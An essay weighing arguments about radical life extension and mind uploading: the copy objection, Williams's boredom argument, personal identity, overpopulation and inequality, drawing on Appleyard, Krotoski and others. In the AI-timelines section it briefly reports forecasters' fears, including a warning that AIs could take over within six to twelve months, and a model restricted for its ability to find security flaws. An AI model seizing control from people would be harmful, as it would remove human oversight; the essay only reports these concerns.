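Appleyard argues in the Engelsberg Ideas essay that even if all of this worked, an upload wouldn't save anyone. If the original person survived the process, there would be two individuals with different experiences, and within seconds the one in the computer would be someone else. He quotes Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, who thinks the procedure would create "a digital double".

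Neither Conrad nor Leith mentions this argument in their reviews of the book. Conrad comes closest when he recalls a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger is dismayed to meet his own clone, but his point is about boredom.

Appleyard's version of the objection relies too much on the few seconds' delay. People have new experiences all the time without becoming someone else, and after ten seconds the upload would still share almost all of the original's memories. The objection is stronger without the delay. As soon as the computer starts, there are two of them, one in a chair and one in a machine. If someone shot the one in the chair, that person would die, and the upload's survival would be no comfort to someone who wanted to go on living.

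Supporters of uploading don't help their case much by pointing out that the scan would kill the original, so there would never be two. Whether the upload is you would then depend on what happened to a different body, and a technician could turn a mere double into you by destroying the original. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares an upload to a photo, since the file on your computer simply is the photo. But uploading a photo usually leaves the first file on the phone, and nobody minds which copy survives because a photo, unlike a person, has no interest in its own future.

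The better reply is to imagine a slower procedure. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a tiny device that receives and sends exactly the same signals. The patient stays awake and notices nothing, and almost everyone would agree that the patient has survived, since people lose neurons all the time. The surgeon continues one neuron at a time until the whole brain is artificial. No single replacement seems to kill the patient. If the patient is still the same person at the end, a mind can move to a machine and survive.

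An opponent can reply that small steps can add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time, so the absence of a fatal step doesn't prove that the patient survived. Leith similarly asks whether someone whose ordinary body was kept alive for 1,000 years would still be the same person. The opponent can also accept the slow procedure but still reject the scan, because the slow procedure keeps a single mind running without a break and the scan starts a second one.

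Appleyard and Schneider assume that a person is one particular thing with a continuous history, so even an exact duplicate would be somebody else. Andregg, who promises that a good upload "should feel like you", assumes that a person is a pattern of memories, values and habits, which can continue wherever it runs. Two uploads from one scan are a problem for the pattern view, because they are two separate things and so cannot both be identical to the original. Its defenders can reply that what matters is having some continuation, and that two would be even better than one. The continuity view also has a problem if the surgeon keeps the old neurons and reassembles them, because the original brain and the artificial one would then both have a claim to be the same person.

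On balance, the copy objection succeeds against the scan, at least for someone who wants to avoid dying. Someone who mainly wants their family to have company, or their book to get finished, might be happy with a copy. The objection is much weaker against gradual replacement, but nobody has a device that could replace one neuron, let alone 86 billion.

### Are machines already immortal?

The rest of Appleyard's essay discusses the rich and powerful people interested in longer lives. He reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has invested $180 million in the hope of adding ten years to human life, and that a microphone caught Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that people could live to 150 this century. He worries about a crowded planet where 160-year-olds have huge numbers of descendants. He also thinks the fashion for "wellness" presents illness and death as personal failures. His main claim is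 that technologists have already created an immortal being in the form of a machine.

His example is Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, which he says thinks so independently that it is "for the moment, closed down" for fear that it might break into all the world's banks. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model on 7 April 2026, it restricted access but did not shut the model off. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic (2026) named JPMorganChase among its launch partners, so one of the banks was helping with the defence.

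"Closed down" may fit a later episode. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that government directives had led to the withdrawal of earlier Mythos and Fable models. If Appleyard was writing during that suspension, he was right about the closure, but it didn't last. In October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security teams. On 9 November it opened Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, to all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

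A deeper problem with the claim about immortality is that it requires Appleyard to count all of a program's copies as one thing, which he refuses to do for a person. A program does not age, but it lasts only because people keep copying it and paying for the computers. A popular model also runs as many separate copies at once, each handling a different conversation. By the test Appleyard applies to human uploads, those copies would become different individuals within seconds, and most would be very short-lived.

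### Kurzweil's date in late 2026

Kurzweil's date of 2045 now looks late for AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecast dates on 10 November 2026 after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November had been less than 4%.

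All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is similar to the moment when Kurzweil's computers begin designing their successors, but it would come eighteen years before his date. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects similar forecasts from the same weeks, including Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many people are sceptical.

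Uploading is further away. In May 2026 the Allen Institute estimated that complete emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly were three to eight years away and that a human one was "likely a few decades away", which could easily mean after 2045. Kurzweil may therefore have expected uploading too early, though he may also have expected thinking machines too late. Superhuman AI researchers would presumably speed up the work. AI has already made tracing neurons much cheaper, but the main shortage is of experimental data, and people still have to slice brains and make recordings from living animals to collect it.

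People who hope to live forever may not want the singularity to come quickly, either. Kurzweil's readers are taking pills to live long enough to reach it, but some forecasters fear it could kill them. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to make such AI systems safe, and Mowshowitz reports Paul Christiano's warning that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

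Faster AI wouldn't settle the copy objection, because a better scan only makes a more accurate double. It could be more useful to people who accept the gradual replacement argument, if it led to an implant that could replace a single neuron.

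## Whether death gives life its meaning

Appleyard's closing argument would still apply if de Grey and Kurzweil got everything they wanted. The unsigned review on Fight Aging! that asked readers whether they were deathists or immortalists quotes it. In the quoted passage, Appleyard concludes that people build all their stories, myths and meanings on death, or more exactly on "a knowable, shared progress from the cradle to the grave". If people lived forever, he says, "love itself will die of thirst, a thirst for death". The reviewer thought he was "profoundly right".

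In steps, the argument runs:

1. People build their stories and values on a passage from birth through old age to death, which everyone shares and can see coming.
2. Without that passage, the stories and values would lose their sense.
3. Ending ageing would remove the passage.
4. So love would lose its sense, along with everything else people value.

The first step is reasonable as history. Conrad similarly says that the Greeks invented tragedy because they saw human beings as defined by mortality. Their gods did not have to die, and animals did not know in advance that they would.

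The second step is much weaker, because people often go on valuing something after the conditions that produced it have gone. Farmers who might starve in a bad year held the first harvest festivals, and well-fed people still enjoy them. Love is an especially awkward example for Appleyard, because a widow who hopes to meet her husband in heaven expects to love him forever and doesn't think eternity will spoil it. In his essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Appleyard himself says that some religions succeed precisely because they offer life after death. He could answer that believers have never seriously pictured the ten-thousandth year. To defend that answer, he would have to show what goes wrong in a very long life.

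### Boredom

Leith reports that Appleyard pictures a retirement home full of ancient people who look about 28, "sitting in plastic armchairs, staring vacantly at nothing in particular".

Conrad brings in the Struldbruggs from *Gulliver's Travels*, who live forever but keep getting older and feebler. They are a poor guide to what the immortalists want, which is to stay young. In *Old People Are People Too*, an essay for a debate on the website Cato Unbound, de Grey calls this mistake the Tithonus error, after the Trojan whose goddess lover asked Zeus to make him immortal but forgot to ask for eternal youth. Appleyard doesn't make the mistake, since the people in his armchairs are physically young but have run out of things to care about.

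The best-known philosophical argument for this outcome is Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). Neither Conrad nor Leith connects Appleyard with it. Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. By the time of the play, she has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies.

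Williams explained Elina's condition by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that you will be alive. Someone who wants to die, for example, may still want painkillers while they are alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see your daughter grow up, gives you a reason to be alive. Elina has no categorical desires left. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her, because only so many things can happen that make sense to a person of a particular character, and eventually they will all have happened.

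John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), which Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises. He agreed that some pleasures exhaust themselves. If you climb a mountain to prove to yourself that you can, you have no reason to climb it again. Other pleasures, such as good food, music and sex, are repeatable. People tire of these too if they repeat them mechanically, but the appetite returns with enough time and variety in between, and Fischer saw no reason why it should ever stop returning.

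Some of these examples don't quite answer Williams's point. Wanting dinner is usually a conditional desire, and hardly anybody stays alive for it. Music is a better example, and friendship and research are better still, because they can give a person a reason to want to be alive next year and because their supply isn't fixed. Other people keep writing novels, and new diseases keep appearing. Williams seems to assume that life offers a finite supply of interests, which a person with enough time must eventually exhaust.

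Fischer also thought Williams had set the standard too high. As Burley (2009) explains, Williams required that boredom be unthinkable in an endless life, and Fischer pointed out that nobody asks this of an ordinary life. A person can be bored for most of their fifties and still be glad to have lived. Similarly, a dull century in an endless life would matter a great deal only if the boredom never ended.

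Nobody has lived beyond 122, so there is no direct evidence either way, and both sides have borrowed from fiction. Steven Poole's main criticism of Appleyard's book in his Guardian review, which Fight Aging!'s *Another "Live Forever or Die Trying" Review* reprints, was that it overlooked the science-fiction writers who had long been asking the same questions. The long-lived people in novels by Iain M. Banks and Peter F. Hamilton have scholarly, colourful lives and one partner after another, and they don't seem bored.

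Čapek chose to make Elina miserable in his play, just as a novelist can choose to leave out the dull centuries. Such novels can still show that a long and interesting life is conceivable, which casts doubt on Williams's claim that boredom is inevitable, but they can't establish how many people would manage it. Some would presumably end up in the plastic armchairs, as some people of 80 already have, while others seem able to take an interest in almost anything. Anyone who did end up there could stop the treatment, as Elina did.

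### A thousand years of memories

Leith's question about whether someone would still be the same person after a thousand years differs from the copy objection to uploading because it concerns a single, uninterrupted life. The worry is that too little of the original person would be left.

Memory alone would not hold such a life together. If a woman forgot half of her remaining memories of her first thirty years in each century that followed, she would have about a thousandth of them left after ten centuries. This should trouble some immortalists more than it troubles Appleyard. Smith-Ruiu (2025), in *Big tech's futile attempt to kill death*, says that the immortalists of Silicon Valley all follow the philosopher John Locke, who held that consciousness makes someone the same self over time. He remarks that they don't want to be remembered but "want to be remembering". Yet at 1,030 the woman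 would remember almost nothing of being 30. The usual repair to Locke's theory is to count a chain of overlapping memories as enough, so that at 1,030 she remembers being 900, at 900 she remembered being 800, and so on back to the start.

Williams also worried that if Elina escaped boredom through a change of character, the woman enjoying the new interests might have so little in common with her that Elina had no reason to look forward to that life. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) answers with the case of a toddler, who has good reason to live into adulthood despite coming to want things that no toddler would consider. The comparison slightly understates the problem, because a toddler's parents know roughly what growing up leads to, while nobody knows what a person is like after nine centuries. But it shows that a large change in what someone wants need not make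 survival worthless to them.

Even if the toddler comparison fails, the identity argument gives no reason to prefer ageing. If somebody else has gradually replaced the woman of 30 by the age of 1,030, the original woman has still lasted for several centuries, whereas with ageing she would have died at about 80. Appleyard would also find it hard to apply both this argument and the boredom argument to the same person, because someone who has changed beyond recognition is unlikely to be tired of the things that bored her at 300.

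### Population, prison and money

Appleyard also thought that a society of such people would work badly. Leith quotes him as writing, "There is, in the developed world, a major death shortage." In 2026 he was still worrying about overpopulation.

The arithmetic supports his claim. A stable population has room for one birth a year for every 80 people if the average lifespan is 80, but only one for every 1,200 people at Steven Austad's average of 1,200 years. Ronald Bailey, a science journalist who took part in the debate with de Grey, replied that the countries with the highest life expectancy already have the lowest fertility, and that people with centuries ahead of them could put off having children. But if people now become parents at about 30 and live to 80, people who lived to 1,200 would have to wait until about 450 to keep the same number of generations alive at once.

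Leith wonders whether twenty years in prison would deter an immortal from a terrible crime. Twenty years is a quarter of an 80-year life but less than 2% of a 1,200-year one. Still, each day in prison would be as long as it is now, and the prisoner's friends would be no more likely to wait. Taking away a quarter of a 1,200-year life would require a 300-year sentence, which few people would consider humane.

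Compound interest is a more serious problem. £10,000 invested at 3% above inflation becomes about £33,000 in 40 years and £3.7 million in 200. Money can go on compounding after its owner dies, but heirs usually divide it. If a family left the same sum invested for 200 years and each share was split between two children for six generations, 64 heirs would end up with about £58,000 each, while an immortal saver would keep the full £3.7 million. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because other people would be getting richer as well. If the economy grew by 2% a year, it would be about 52 times its present size after 200 years, and the saver's share of it would have risen about sevenfold. A tax on large fortunes could correct this, unless their owners had gained enough political influence over the 200 years to block it.

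The bioethicist Daniel Callahan, then 77, replied to de Grey by quoting the economist Kenneth Boulding: "When death is postponed, so is promotion." Bailey answered that Bill Gates founded Microsoft at 20 instead of waiting for a top job at IBM, and that countries can limit how long a president serves. Term limits are less help against a dictator, and the political scientist Diana Schaub asked in the same debate whether a thousand-year lifespan would mean a thousand years of someone like Stalin. Bailey thought it would be better to prevent tyranny than to have everybody die before 100 as a precaution. That is a fair reply, but many tyrants have survived every attempt to stop them and ruled until they died naturally, so ageing has done some good by ending their rule.

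A society could reduce most of these harms by changing its laws, and they don't show that a long life would be meaningless to the person living it. De Grey thinks the right question is whether the side effects of ending ageing would outweigh the suffering it prevents. To justify ageing, the social harms would have to outweigh most of the 100,000 deaths a day that immortalists talk about.

### Who gets to choose

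Writing at Fight Aging!, Reason saw "nothing wrong with choosing death and oblivion", though he thought many people were choosing it without knowing what medicine might soon offer. He objected to their choosing it for everybody else. The danger was real, since somebody had just petitioned the prime minister, on a British government website, to ban all research aimed solely at extending life past 70. Neither Conrad nor Leith reports that Appleyard wanted such a ban.

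Reason also quoted a 93-year-old blogger who knew he had to die fairly soon and said, "I just don't like the idea." He had letters to write and places he had never managed to visit. Callahan, by contrast, said nobody thought it a tragedy when his mother died of cancer at 86, because she had had a good and full life, and he expected people to feel much the same about his own death. It would be wrong to force Callahan to live to 300, and for the same reason we can infer little from his contentment about what the blogger should have.

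Poole went further than Reason and called freedom from death the condition of all other possible freedoms. In his 2017 article, he also mocked the idea that life has meaning only because it ends, remarking that someone about to be murdered by an Isis fanatic might not embrace it. The joke is slightly unfair, since most deathists defend death at the end of a full life, but it does count against anyone who says that any kind of ending gives life meaning.

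Individual choice answers the arguments from boredom and identity well, because those concern what a long life would be like for the person living it. It answers Appleyard's main argument less completely, because that argument is about a *shared* passage. If nearly everyone took the treatment, a woman who refused it would grow old among friends who still looked 29, without the common experience of ageing that Appleyard values. But someone loses out either way, since at present people like the blogger have to age whether they want to or not. His loss seems greater than hers, because he would miss the rest of his life rather than a common experience.

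Čapek's play ends with a version of this dispute. After Elina refuses the elixir, a young woman destroys the formula, and some older men protest.

### Death without old age

Appleyard's argument that love needs death has a gap. The medically immortal would still die eventually, so he has to explain why a distant and unpredictable death would not be enough.

1000-Word Philosophy mentions philosophers who think that immortals would stop valuing their health, their safety or the people they love. That may be true of beings who cannot die, but medically immortal people could still die in accidents. A medically immortal woman could lose her husband in a car crash tomorrow, and might drive more carefully than we do because she had more to lose. At Austad's rate of risk, a couple would have 600 years together on average before one of them died, and the survivor could then expect another 1,200 alone.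 Grief might well be worse than it is now. Life would also still have deadlines other than death, since a child is six for only a year, however long the parents live.

The boredom argument, by contrast, doesn't depend on living forever. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on new technology, John Danaher explains the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that Williams's reasoning applies just as much to a very long life. Elina was only 342. At Austad's rate, about 78% of medically immortal people aged 42 would reach that age, so if Williams was right about her, most of them would be bored before an accident killed them.

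The medically immortal would lose the timetable of life. As Schaub said, death would come, "but not as a predictable culmination of a life cycle". If the risk of death never rises, a man of 900 can expect as many more years as a man of 30, and nobody is ever middle-aged. First Things' *New Book on Unwise and Futile Human Immortality Quest* quotes the science writer Jonathan Weiner making a similar point about Shakespeare's seven ages of man. He thought much of their drama came from "the sense of an ending".

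This is the strongest part of Appleyard's case, and the word "knowable" in his conclusion suggests that he recognized this. The effect on families would be particularly severe. Children now usually outlive their parents because older people die sooner. If everyone had the same risk of death at every age, a grown-up child would be as likely to die first as the parent. A mother of two would have a two-in-three chance of outliving at least one of them. She and her children would probably have had centuries together by then, and many parents would accept that bargain, but people have good reason to value a life in which the old die first.

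But the timetable is more recent than Appleyard implies. De Grey points out that most people once died of things unrelated to ageing, such as hunger, cold and wild animals. The people who made the oldest myths could not count on reaching old age, and they often buried their children. Appleyard could reply that they still saw their elders growing frail and knew that nobody would live to 300. That is true, but human meanings have already survived one very large change in when people expect to die.

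As Srinivasan explains in *After the Meteor Strike*, Scheffler asks his readers to imagine that a meteor will destroy humanity thirty days after they die of natural causes. He thinks that most of their projects would stop seeming worthwhile, even though their own lives would be no shorter. If he is right, people need to believe that human life will go on after them for those projects to seem worthwhile. Medical immortality would not threaten that belief, though a world with very few children might be duller to leave behind.

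So the claim that love would die of thirst and the identity argument both fail. Boredom remains a risk for some people, and the social harms are real. Appleyard is also right that the end of ageing would take away a shape that human lives share, but he has not shown that people couldn't find another.

### Krotoski's immortalists

The same dispute appears in *The Immortalists: The Death of Death and the Race for Eternal Life* (2025), by the broadcaster Aleks Krotoski. Like Appleyard, she met people who want to defeat death, but these people have become much richer since 2007. In *The Immortalists*, Vilanova (2026) contrasts the privileged few whom Krotoski interviews with the majority, who accept that they will die and take comfort in a myth of their choosing. The Skeptic's *The immortality cult, cryonics, and the Arizona way of death* notes that the engineering view of the body suits Silicon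 Valley well, and finds it "not so funny" any more.

Krotoski contrasts the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who tracks his own body in extraordinary detail, with the epic of Gilgamesh. According to Smith-Ruiu, she concludes from the epic that mortality makes life what it is, and that people find meaning in works and love rather than in prolonging their lives. But finding meaning in works and love doesn't depend on mortality. A woman of 500 could still build a city wall or love her friends, and she would have had more time for both.

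Smith-Ruiu's main objection is political. She thinks a small group of wealthy believers is testing treatments privately, setting the terms for everyone else and turning extra years into a status symbol. She says she isn't accusing longevity research of fraud. Penguin, her publisher, asks whether a handful of Silicon Valley powerbrokers should be "the architects of our forever".

Appleyard and Krotoski would therefore want different things from a treatment that worked. Giving it to everyone for free would address much of her complaint but make his worse, because hardly anybody would still be growing old.
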